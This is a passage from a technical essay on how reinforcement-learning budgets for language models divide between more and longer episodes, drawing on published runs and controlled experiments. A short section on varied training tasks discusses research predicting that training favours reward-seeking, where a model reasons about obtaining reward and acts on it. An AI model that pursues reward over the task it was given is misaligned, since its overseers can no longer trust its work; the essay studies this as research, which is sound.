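where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a penalty for drifting from that model. Informally, the coefficient is the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a high reward turns up by chance. A cleverer algorithm can get by with fewer reward checks than this. But Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that works by sampling from the model can avoid drawing roughly $C_{\text{cov}}$ responses in the worst case, unless the penalty for drifting is strong enough to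 impose a smaller limit.

This supports counting complete episodes, but Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step can depend on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. If a task needs 1,000 right choices and the starting model makes each with probability 0.99, the coverage ratio is about 23,000 for the whole response but about 1.01 for each choice. The theory assumes the learner can return to intermediate points, much as *SPROUT* returns an agent to a saved state. These results apply to a simplified class of policies, in which training adjusts weights on fixed features of the text, so they describe large language models only roughly.

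### Counting new states

Classical reinforcement learning also measures exploration by counting the states a learner has visited. In *count-based exploration*, the algorithm records the number of visits $n$ to each state or state-action pair, and adds a bonus to the reward that shrinks as $n$ grows. With a typical bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the hundredth visit earns a tenth of the bonus that the first did. This encourages the learner to visit states it has seldom reached, even if it has never found a reward there.

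The two runs differ greatly by this measure. Suppose that each decision point has three equally likely options and that every sequence of choices leads to a different state. Run A can reach at most 88,572 states beyond the start, because that is the number of possible sequences of 1 to 10 choices. Its million episodes mostly revisit those states. Run B's episodes soon diverge from one another and reach about 9.9 million states, but almost all of these occur many choices into an episode, and possibly none of them matter for reward.

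Counting distinct responses is a serious problem for language models, because two solutions that differ in one variable name are different texts, and a simple count would treat nearly every response as new. A useful count has to group equivalent texts, which requires judging which differences matter. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* has a version of this problem when it measures distinct reasoning states.

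A learner doesn't always need to visit many states either. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with a bound for algorithms that use exploration bonuses and with the *covering length*, the number of episodes of random action needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. The bonus-based bound was typically closer to the amount of experience PPO actually needed, but it was poor at ranking environments by difficulty, with a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the covering length. Both are calculated as if the learner had to visit everything, but PPO can often find the best policy without doing so.

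### More varied training tasks

The number of different tasks the episodes cover, which the two runs leave unspecified, can determine which strategies gain from training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

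Spreading training across many environments could favour strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one. For example, a trick might work in a single environment, where the model tries it once in 100,000 episodes. If the developer runs a million episodes in that environment, the trick appears 10 times on average. If the developer divides them equally among 1,000 environments, it appears 0.01 times on average. Each environment may have its own trick, so the model may still find 10 tricks in total, but each success strengthens a different one. An equally rare strategy that works everywhere also appears 10 times on average, and every success strengthens that same strategy.

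This argument depends on updates in one environment carrying over to others. Cheng and colleagues derive a formula for such transfer in their model. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $\pi_t$ the policy at time $t$, the probability of strategy $z$ on a new prompt $x'$ is

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x', x_i)}$$

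where $c(x', x_i)$ measures how much the new prompt overlaps with training prompt $x_i$. If training makes a strategy ten times as likely on each of three prompts, and each overlap is 0.5, its weight on the new prompt rises about 32-fold. After long training, the strategies that survive are those that work on the most training prompts, weighted by overlap. They may be useless on the new prompt, in which case the model gets worse at it. The derivation assumes that the training prompts share no features with one another, which is unlikely for real tasks.

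An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, applies similar reasoning to *reward-seeking*, a model's habit of reasoning about how to obtain reward and acting on it. In each environment, the simulated learner either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill, and it improves whichever approach it uses more. Improvements transfer partly to other environments. In the simulations, training on more environments could offset a lower initial chance of reward-seeking, and the trade-off was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. This holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

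Training in the simulations continues until behaviour stops changing, so they don't test the prediction about fixed compute. They also assume that getting better at the local skill doesn't help a reward-seeker. One commenter argued that the model should include how hard each skill is to learn and use. If reward-seeking works only in combination with the local skill, it may be easier to keep improving the local skill alone.

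## What published training runs report about episode counts and lengths

Runs A and B are imaginary. Developers have published figures for some real runs, but nobody designed those runs to test how episode length affects discovery. A developer usually sets the model, tasks, length cap and budget together, and training often stops when the budget runs out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), repeat runs ended after 180, 230 and 312 steps because the compute grant allowed no more, not because performance had levelled off. Figures like these only occasionally show what would have happened under different choices.

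### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Few runs since R1-Zero have been published with such complete figures. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Nature version of DeepSeek's paper, confirms the count of about 5.3 million episodes over 10,400 steps. It also explains that a step is one update of the weights, not one round of sampling. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek split these at random into 16 batches, one for each update. The run therefore had only 650 rounds of sampling. If a rare strategy succeeded early in a round, it could not become more common until the next round, up to 8,192 answers later.

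The 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies about 208,000 different questions and an average of 26 attempts at each. The model therefore had only about 26 chances to find a trick that worked on only one question, even though the run contained millions of episodes.

Ord reads DeepSeek's chart as showing that answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the growth was linear, answers averaged 4,750 tokens, and 4.1 million episodes used about 19.5 billion tokens. At a constant 500 tokens per answer, the same number of tokens would have been enough for about 39 million episodes, or 9.5 times as many.

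The missing 35 million episodes may not have been a loss. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run, and a 500-token answer leaves little room for the checking and reconsidering that Guo and colleagues observed as answers grew. DeepSeek did not train a comparison model with short answers, so nobody knows how much of the gain depended on length.

Episodes used the most tokens after DeepSeek doubled the length cap at step 8,200. The average length jumped even though it had been far below the old cap, so the old cap had presumably been cutting off a minority of very long answers. Even if the average had stayed at 9,000 tokens, the last 2,400 steps would have used about 11 billion tokens, more than a third of the run's total for less than a quarter of its episodes.

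### Agent runs

*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) trained an agent that writes research reports, first on short episodes and then on long ones, using the same eight A100 chips. In the first stage, each episode was a single action, and training ran for 200 steps with 8 prompts and 8 attempts at each, which makes 12,800 episodes in about two days. In the second stage, each episode covered the whole process of writing a report, and training ran for 50 steps with 8 prompts and 4 attempts at each, which makes 1,600 episodes in about four days. A complete report therefore took about 16 times as much machine time as a single action. The two stages also used different tasks, so the ratio is specific to this project, but longer episodes almost certainly take more machine time each.

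In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the limit on episode length during a single training run. Their agent, a model with 9 billion parameters, answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images. The limit was 25 turns for the first 5 training steps, 50 for the next 10 and 75 for the last 10. The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five, far below the limit. Generating the 512 episodes for each step took an average of 14.8 minutes in the first five steps and 25.3 minutes after that, with a peak of 36.2. At the initial speed, the same total time would have allowed about 39 steps instead of 25, or about 20,000 episodes instead of 12,800.

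Failed episodes contained more tool calls on average than successful ones at every step that Tai and colleagues plot, so some of the extra length probably went into searches that were already failing. The whole project also used more than 12,800 episodes, because the developers went back to step 20 and continued with different settings. They have not added up the episodes across all the branches.

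Episode lengths can also have a long tail that the average doesn't show. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on simulated planning problems, such as restocking a warehouse when demand is hidden until the agent asks about it. Each of the 34 training steps used 64 environments with 16 episodes per environment, for a total of 34,816 episodes. Each episode could last up to 1,000 turns and 120,000 generated tokens. In tests of the trained model, the median episode took 31 turns, the mean was 59.7, and the 95th percentile was 211, so the longest 5% of episodes contained at least a sixth of all the turns. Lengths during training may have been different.

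Some runs are very small. In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 2,304 episodes of up to 100 turns to train a model that plans a robot's actions. Imitating a stronger model had first raised its success rate from 18.1% to 65.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.0%. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI counts 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 answers per problem, and estimates about 10,000 tokens per answer from a chart. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the software company Cursor, describes a far larger run for a commercial coding agent, but its main text gives no totals.

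The table counts rounds of sampling rather than updates, because some runs make several updates from one round.

| Run | Source | Rounds of sampling | Episodes | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Guo and colleagues | 650 | 5.3 million | about 500 tokens, rising to 9,000 by step 8,000 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Epoch AI | 90 | 46,080 | about 10,000 tokens |
| AgentCPM-Report, first stage | *AgentCPM-Report* | 200 | 12,800 | one action |
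| AgentCPM-Report, second stage | *AgentCPM-Report* | 50 | 1,600 | a complete report |
| Long-MDR | Tai and colleagues | 25 | 12,800 | 14.3 tool calls, rising to 21.7 |
| VHD-Play | Shen and colleagues | 34 | 34,816 | median 31 turns, mean 59.7 (after training) |
| AgenticRoboRL | Liu and colleagues | 6 | 2,304 | up to 100 turns |
| Composer 2 | *Composer 2 Technical Report* | no total | no total | up to hundreds of tool calls |

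The table's gap between agents trained on thousands of episodes and reasoning models trained on millions partly reflects differences in hardware and prior training. Most of the agent runs are research projects with little hardware (16 chips for Long-MDR), while R1-Zero was a major company's flagship experiment. Most of the agents had also learned from a stronger model's examples first, which left less for reinforcement learning to do. *CUA-Gym* (2026) used more hardware, training computer-use agents for 1,000 steps on 192 or 512 chips, or about 23,000 and 61,000 chip-hours. The Microsoft AI run whose turn counts Lambert reproduces generated at least a million episodes in one day. At that rate it would pass R1-Zero's total within six days, even though its software tasks averaged 249 turns. A large enough budget can evidently increase both the length and the number of episodes.

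A run can have many episodes in total but few attempts at each task. Shen and colleagues used 2,176 environments, each for one group of 16 episodes. Cursor never trained Composer 2 twice on the same prompt. In such runs, a larger compute budget adds tasks rather than attempts per task, so the chance of finding a trick that works on only one task depends on the group size.

### What counts as one episode

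Reports on agent training don't always count the same thing. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four units in *AgentJet*, a training system from Alibaba. An episode has its usual meaning. A turn is one request to the model and its response. A message is a block of text from one author, such as the user, the model or the environment. A sample is a sequence of tokens used to update the weights.

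One episode can produce many samples because an agent usually resends the whole history to the model with every request. A coding agent that works for 40 turns produces 40 sequences, each repeating most of the one before. AgentJet merges a sequence into a longer one that begins with the same content, so in the simplest case the 40 become one. On AppWorld, a set of tasks for agents, this made updates 6.25 times as fast.

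Whether two sequences merge can depend on the matching method. The Qwen3 models' standard format removes the model's earlier reasoning from the history once a new turn begins. Two sequences may then match under AgentJet's text comparison but differ in their tokens. Text matching merges them into one sample and exact token matching leaves them as two, even though the agent did the same thing.

Liu and colleagues treated each response from their robot planner as a separate unit of training, using at most 16 responses per episode. The 2,304 episodes produced 26,052 responses and 206 weight updates. All the responses in an episode share a single outcome, so counting responses as episodes would overstate the number of independent attempts by a factor of more than 11.

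Composer 2, by contrast, joins several generations into one episode. When the text reaches a fixed length, the model writes a summary and continues from it and a few notes on the state of the task. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so training makes the model more likely to write summaries that preserve what the agent needs. Such an episode can be much longer than the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Counting each stretch between summaries as an episode would raise the total without adding any final rewards or new attempts at a task.

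An episode may also involve several agents, as in one AgentJet experiment where a group of agents plays Werewolves, a party game of hidden roles. If the agents share one model, that model can take many turns in an episode even if each agent takes only one. If they use different models, one episode can train all of them.

Cursor's system can load new weights while an agent is working, so a long episode may start with one version of the model and end with a newer one. This keeps the training data more up to date, and it means that behaviour training has just strengthened can appear in episodes that began before the update.

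Some systems generate episodes they don't train on. Shen and colleagues started 18 attempts per environment and kept 16, so they started about 39,000 episodes to get 34,816. AgentJet has an option to keep sampling until enough tasks have episodes with different rewards, which GRPO needs. Training can't reinforce a rare strategy that appears only in discarded episodes.

### Pressures to keep episodes short

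Long episodes slow training. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that a GRPO step took 266 seconds on average, including 264 seconds generating episodes. Each round lasts until its longest episode finishes, and that episode was nearly always a reasoning answer at or near the 16,000-token limit. Such an answer took 157 seconds when the system generated 102 tokens per second, but 446 seconds when it slowed to 36. Developers therefore have a reason to cap episode length even if the average is low. Slow evaluation also slows training. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluating the attempts took too long.

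Developers can also make length costly for the model. Cursor subtracts a penalty from Composer 2's reward:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+bx)^{1-s}-1}{b(1-s)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns, and the constants $b$ and $s$ set the shape of the curve. With $b = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, for illustration, the penalty is 2 at $x = 3$ and 18 at $x = 99$, so 33 times as much effort brings only 9 times the penalty. Each additional tool call adds much less to the penalty on a task that needs hundreds of them than on an easy task. This encourages the model to be quick where it can without giving up on hard problems.

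Ordinary GRPO would magnify small differences in this penalty. Suppose all 16 episodes in a group succeed, but the penalty leaves half with a reward of 1.00 and half with 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1, the same as for eight successes and eight failures. Cursor therefore leaves out the division, so the advantages are only 0.005 and −0.005. Composer 2 learned to save effort by making several tool calls at once, which reduces the number of turns but not necessarily the number of actions.

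Tai and colleagues penalise waste more directly. They subtract 0.1 points when the agent repeats a search, and 0.1 from a failed episode if the agent got stuck repeating phrases or used up a turn's token limit without a useful result. But they also subtract 0.1 from a failed episode if the agent gave up after fewer than three tool calls, which encourages longer episodes.

Summaries reduce the amount of old text that the model has to process, though they don't necessarily shorten episodes. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, compared Composer's own summaries with those produced by a carefully written prompt. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the others, and reduced accuracy by only half as much. In one test, an early version of the model worked for 170 turns to make the game Doom run on an unusual simulated processor,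 and condensed more than 100,000 tokens of history into about 1,000. Without summaries, an attempt of that length might not have fitted into the context window. Because summaries reduce the compute needed for long episodes, they may well lead developers to run longer ones.

Giving an agent advice during training can shorten its episodes. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) compares ways of advising a coding agent. Hints close to the answer cut the tokens per episode by 40.8% compared with ordinary GRPO, which would allow 69% more episodes for the same number of tokens. Explanations of when and why a repair strategy works, without the concrete fix, cut them by 14.5%, which would allow 17% more episodes.

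Near-answer hints shortened episodes more than explanations did, but they produced a worse agent. When tested without advice after training, agents trained with hints solved an average of 32.7% of tasks, compared with 38.3% for those trained with explanations and 35.3% for those trained with ordinary GRPO. With the hints, the agent could skip finding the relevant code and working out the change, so it got less practice at both. The hints also produced fewer groups with both successes and failures, 39.0% against 46.5% with explanations, but because hinted episodes were much shorter, they would still have supplied about 20% more such groups per token. The number of episodes with a usable learning signal is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will learn if those episodes leave out the difficult choices.

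The ordinary GRPO agent trained on twice as many episodes as the agents with advice but still finished behind the one with explanations. This shows that a large difference in episode quality can outweigh a twofold difference in quantity. It isn't a clean test of the value of extra episodes, though, because the explanations came from another model and took extra compute.

### Growth in reinforcement-learning compute

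OpenAI presented a chart suggesting that o3 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. The presenters did not explain what kind of compute the chart showed, so Epoch AI inferred that it was reinforcement-learning compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected that this compute could keep growing tenfold every few months for perhaps another year. It would then reach the scale of the largest training runs, and its growth would slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

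The SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert shows, in which the post-training share of compute grew about 2.4-fold a year, fits this forecast reasonably well. If total compute grew threefold a year, as OpenAI's data-centre capacity did from 2023 to 2025, post-training compute grew about sevenfold a year. This figure is rough because it combines two companies' shares with one company's capacity, and because post-training includes more than reinforcement learning. Growth can't stay that fast for long, since the post-training share is already 55% and can't double again.

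Further growth depends mainly on the supply of chips and how well they run agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Sampling episodes is much the same work as running agents, so the second figure may be the better guide to how many tokens developers can generate in training. If episodes lengthened 3.3-fold a year, in line with METR's measure of task length, the number of episodes would grow by about 40% a year at the higher rate and shrink by about 20% at the lower one. Both figures measure what the chips can do, and developers use only some of that capacity for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also thinks reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient in its use of compute since o1 and o3.

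Among other developers, the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning varies so much that a single growth rate for the whole industry would mean little. Epoch AI puts it below 0.01% of pretraining compute for Phi-4-reasoning and below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 chip-hours for a 40-step reinforcement-learning run, out of about 53,000 for all recorded training stages. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining its base model.

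Estimates of individual runs can also be far off. For its o1 baseline, Epoch AI used an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 20% as much compute as pretraining. The figures later published in Nature rule this out for R1-Zero, which would have generated only 211 billion tokens even if every answer had reached the length cap. The real total was probably 30 to 40 billion, if answers averaged between 9,000 and 18,000 tokens after DeepSeek raised the cap. R1 itself went through two further stages of reinforcement learning, but they would have needed more than 100,000 steps with every answer at 32,768 tokens to make up the difference. At Epoch AI's figure for compute per token, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used well under 1% as much compute as pretraining, which left far more room for growth than the estimate suggested.

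Working out the number of episodes from a company's spending is harder still. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve between 5% and 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. That range alone makes the number of calculations in a given number of chip-hours uncertain by a factor of four. The estimate also requires the model's size, the average episode length and the share of compute used for sampling, and frontier companies rarely publish any of these. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe the leading labs as intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning, but there is no public series of episode counts and lengths for successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Without one, nobody outside these companies can measure how quickly their episodes are lengthening or calculate the exponent that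 relates compute to the number of episodes.

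## Experiments that divide a fixed budget between more and longer episodes

A controlled experiment can hold the budget fixed and change only how the developer divides it between more episodes and longer ones. Most such experiments vary the number of episodes per prompt, which a developer can set directly. Fewer vary episode length, and they mostly do so by changing the length cap or the tasks.

### Larger groups or more steps

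The *IsoCompute Playbook* is the most systematic of these studies. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips and measured the budget in episodes, as problems per step × group size × steps. This measure omits episode length, so the study covers how to divide a given number of episodes among those three factors, but not whether to lengthen them.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of maths problems, one easy and one hard. The starting model solved the easy problems in 30% to 60% of attempts and the hard problems in at most one of 16. Cheng and colleagues tried 32 to 1,024 problems per step and group sizes from 8 to 2,048 to find the group size with the best average score on new problems at each budget.

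At small budgets, small groups did best because they allowed more updates. As the budget grew, their scores levelled off and larger groups overtook them. On the easy set, the best group size rose with the budget up to 512, and groups as large as 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard set, it stopped rising earlier, and groups of 512 ended with a lower score than smaller ones. Larger groups also did better at high budgets with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, although the best size varied. The limit also depends on the number of problems. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, the best size stopped rising at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

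Larger groups helped in different ways on the easy and hard problem sets. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts (best@4) and the share with all four correct (worst@4). On easy problems, worst@4 gained most from large groups, so the model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. On hard problems, best@4 gained most, so the model solved more problems at least occasionally. On a third set of problems, none of which the starting model had solved in 128 attempts, larger groups kept improving best@4, while worst@4 peaked at a group size of 64. A developer looking for rare solutions would therefore choose larger groups than one who wants a high average score.

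Some of the benefit has little to do with finding solutions. In theory, a model that trains on a single problem has an error of roughly

$$\frac{a}{nM} + \frac{b}{M}$$

after $M$ steps with groups of $n$ episodes, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. More steps reduce both terms and larger groups only the first, so more steps should be the better choice. But when a model trains on many problems, an update that helps with one can do damage on another. With groups of 8, some easy problems ended training with a success rate near zero, although the model had solved them at least 30% of the time at the start. With groups of 128 and the same budget, progress was more even.

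Cheng and colleagues tried to isolate the benefit of exploration by comparing three runs. The first used groups of 256 episodes, and the second used groups of 64. The third generated 256 episodes to get a precise average reward, but updated the model on a random 64 of them. It did about as well as the second run, and both did worse than the first. This rules out the more precise average as the explanation for the gain, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger groups help through broader exploration. But the comparison doesn't establish that, because the first run also based each update on four times as many episodes, which makes the update less noisy even if none of the extra episodes contains a new approach.

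Counting tokens instead of episodes made the best group size rise less steeply with budget, because the models that did best at high budgets wrote longer answers. The other results changed little. Average answer length varied so little that the two counts were nearly proportional, so this comparison can't show whether episodes or tokens matter more for exploration.

### Hundreds of episodes per prompt

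Larger groups may also help a model that has stopped improving. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps with groups of 16. They continued its training with groups of 16 and, separately, with groups of 512, on the same 64 chips.

| Group size | Additional episodes | Hours | Maths score | Code score | Puzzle score |
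|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With nearly the same number of episodes, the run with groups of 512 scored 0.6 points higher in maths and code and 1.3 points higher on puzzles. These gains are small but probably not due to chance. Across more than 10,000 problems, the average advantage after about 140 hours was 0.33 percentage points, with a very small p-value.

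It is less clear that group size caused the advantage, because the run with large groups also used more episodes per step (65,536, compared with 8,192 in the other run), and Liu and colleagues raised its learning rate to match. The time saved came partly from the chips working more efficiently on many answers to the same prompt. They generated 72.4 episodes per second with large groups and 36.5 with small ones.

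Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for using large groups. In their model of a single update, the sampled options always shift probability towards correct answers overall, but correct options missing from the sample can lose probability. A correct option with a 1% chance per draw is missing from most groups of 16 but only 0.6% of groups of 512. The model treats an answer as a single token, so it provides little evidence about long episodes.

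Very large groups can also fail. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for coding, tested group sizes from 4 to 512 on coding problems, with answers capped at 4,000 tokens. Training collapsed at sizes of 128 and above, and the survey recommends 16 as a default. It doesn't explain the collapse. Cheng and colleagues found that large batches need a learning rate that grows with the square root of the batch size, so the training settings may have caused the collapse, rather than the groups themselves.

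### Whether the large studies conflict

On the face of it, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that group size hardly matters. Their experiments used over 400,000 chip-hours, including a single run of 100,000. They describe each run by an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the pass rate on new problems after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. These parameters distinguish a method that learns quickly from one that ends up with a higher pass rate.

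Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 episodes per prompt, changing the number of prompts to keep the batch at 768 episodes. The ceilings were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595, respectively. Repeat runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, so there is no clear trend, and Khatri and colleagues call group size a second-order choice.

This hardly contradicts the other two studies, because it covers a much narrower range. A batch of 768 cannot hold two groups of 512. Khatri and colleagues say that clearer differences may appear in batches of 2,000 or more. When they increased the total batch size from 768 to 2,048, the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645. The large batches in *BroRL* may therefore account for some of the gain that Liu and colleagues attribute to large groups.

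The disagreement is more serious on hard problems. On a few benchmarks, neither group size brought consistent gains, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 episodes may have been too few, whereas Cheng and colleagues found 512 too many for their hard set. Both could be right because larger groups find more of the rare solutions, but when the budget is limited, extra updates on problems already within reach raise the average score more.

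### What "the same compute" means

These studies also equalise different quantities, so which method does better can depend on the measure used. Cheng and colleagues compare runs with equal numbers of episodes, Khatri and colleagues use chip-hours, and Liu and colleagues report both episodes and hours.

Wilhelm and Kao propose counting calculations. If the model has $N$ parameters, generating $T_g$ tokens and updating on $T_u$ tokens require about

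$$F_{\text{generate}} = c_1 N T_g \qquad F_{\text{update}} = c_2 f N T_u$$

calculations, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $f$ is below 1 because their method trains only a small set of additional weights. By this count, two answers of 1,000 tokens cost the same as one of 2,000, which makes it a natural basis for comparing more episodes with longer ones. When a separate model scored the reasoning, and its calculations came out of the same budget, the share for updates in the best runs fell to about 44%.

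Those shares are a weak guide to spending a budget. In the experiments comparing model sizes, a constant average predicted the reward of left-out runs better than the curves based on the update share did. Wilhelm and Kao also fixed the group size and the length cap, so their main experiments tested neither more episodes nor longer ones. Their groups of two are particularly poor for exploration. With pass-or-fail rewards, the model learns from a pair only if one answer passes and the other fails, which happens at most half the time.

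*History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generating episodes took 91% of training time for a maths model with a cap of 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with caps of 32,000 or above. Much of that time goes on memory access and waiting for the longest answer, which a count of calculations leaves out, so comparing runs at equal calculations is likely to favour long answers more than comparing them at equal hours.

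### Raising the length limit

Khatri and colleagues came closest to testing longer episodes directly. They raised the limit on generated text from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 and kept 768 episodes per step. The performance ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but training took more compute to approach it. The run with the shorter limit made half of its eventual gain in 2,542 chip-hours, while the run with the longer limit took 11,272. By then, the run with the shorter limit had made about 95% of its gain. The longer limit eventually did better, both on new problems from the same collection and on separate benchmarks.

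Longer answers take more compute, so the run with the longer limit had presumably generated fewer episodes at any given budget. Fewer, longer episodes can therefore produce a better model than more, shorter ones, at least in maths and with a large enough budget.

The larger batch of 2,048 had the same ceiling and almost the same midpoint, 10,909 chip-hours. At equal compute, a larger batch groups roughly the same number of episodes into fewer updates, so this result does not show that more episodes and longer ones work equally well.

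A higher limit may also help without any additional exploration, because it lets the model finish answers that would otherwise have been cut off. Khatri and colleagues found that training with batches of 768 usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of answers hit the limit. With the longer limit, this share briefly reached about 4% and then stayed below 2%. The higher performance ceiling could come from finishing these answers, from better reasoning in the long ones, or from both.

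The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compares token limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. The lowest limit clearly hurt complex reasoning, and the highest gave the best results with only moderately longer answers. The comparison is less informative about how to divide a fixed budget, because it was made after 40 steps of each run, and runs with higher limits could use more tokens per step.

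A developer can also start with a low token limit and raise it later. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) measures how much training needlessly lengthens answers to easy prompts. A limit of 8,000 tokens from the start made this worse, while training with 4,000 first and then 8,000 reduced it. As these answers grew, they contained more repeated word pairs and more words associated with second thoughts. The extra tokens would count as exploration in any token-based measure, although much of the text was repetition.

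Results can improve even as answers get shorter. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a set of reasoning problems while the average answer shortened from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The share of answers that hit the 32,000-token limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%.

### Training on chained problems

Another way to lengthen episodes is to give the model longer tasks. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school maths problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next problem. For example, a babysitter's earnings, the answer to one problem, might become the price of a wallet in the next, and the money still needed for the wallet might become the number of pages in a letter in the third. The model earns a reward only if the final answer is right.

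They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Three other models received the same training compute without the stages. The table gives the percentage of test chains that each model solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 |
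| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

Neither more practice on short problems nor training on long chains from the start helped the model much with long chains. Training on long chains helped only after the model had learned to succeed on slightly shorter ones.

Motwani and colleagues explain this by the strength of the learning signal. In their simplified model, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of episodes multiplied by the success rate. If the model gets each link right half the time, it completes a chain of ten about once in 1,024 attempts. It would then need about 500 times as many episodes for an equally clear update as on single problems. If it masters each length before moving on to a longer one, the number of episodes it needs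 grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. The derivation assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier skills and that each length uses separate parameters.

The starting model also did much worse on chains than $r^D$ would imply. It solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved 68.5% of pairs if mistakes were independent, but it solved only 35.1%. It apparently lacked skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

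These skills carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the model trained in stages solved clearly more than the starting model, even when each model had 128 attempts. The model trained on single problems had no such lead. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities.

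The absence of these solutions from the starting model's 128 attempts is good evidence that training did more than make common solutions more reliable. But 128 attempts are too few to show that the starting model could never have produced them, since a solution with a 1 in 1,000 chance would be missing from 128 attempts 88% of the time. The model also learned to solve longer chains of the kind already rewarded, which is different from finding an unexpected way to earn the reward.

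### How many of the extra episodes are different

More episodes help exploration only if some of them differ from the rest. The easiest difference to measure is in their rewards, because a group with identical rewards teaches the model nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $n$ contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that a group includes both a success and a failure is 15% with 16 attempts and 99% with 512. In *BroRL*, the share of episodes in such mixed groups was 41% with groups of 16 and 62% with groups of 512. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign of greater diversity. The measure can overstate diversity, because one success makes all 512 episodes count, even if the other 511 make the same mistake.

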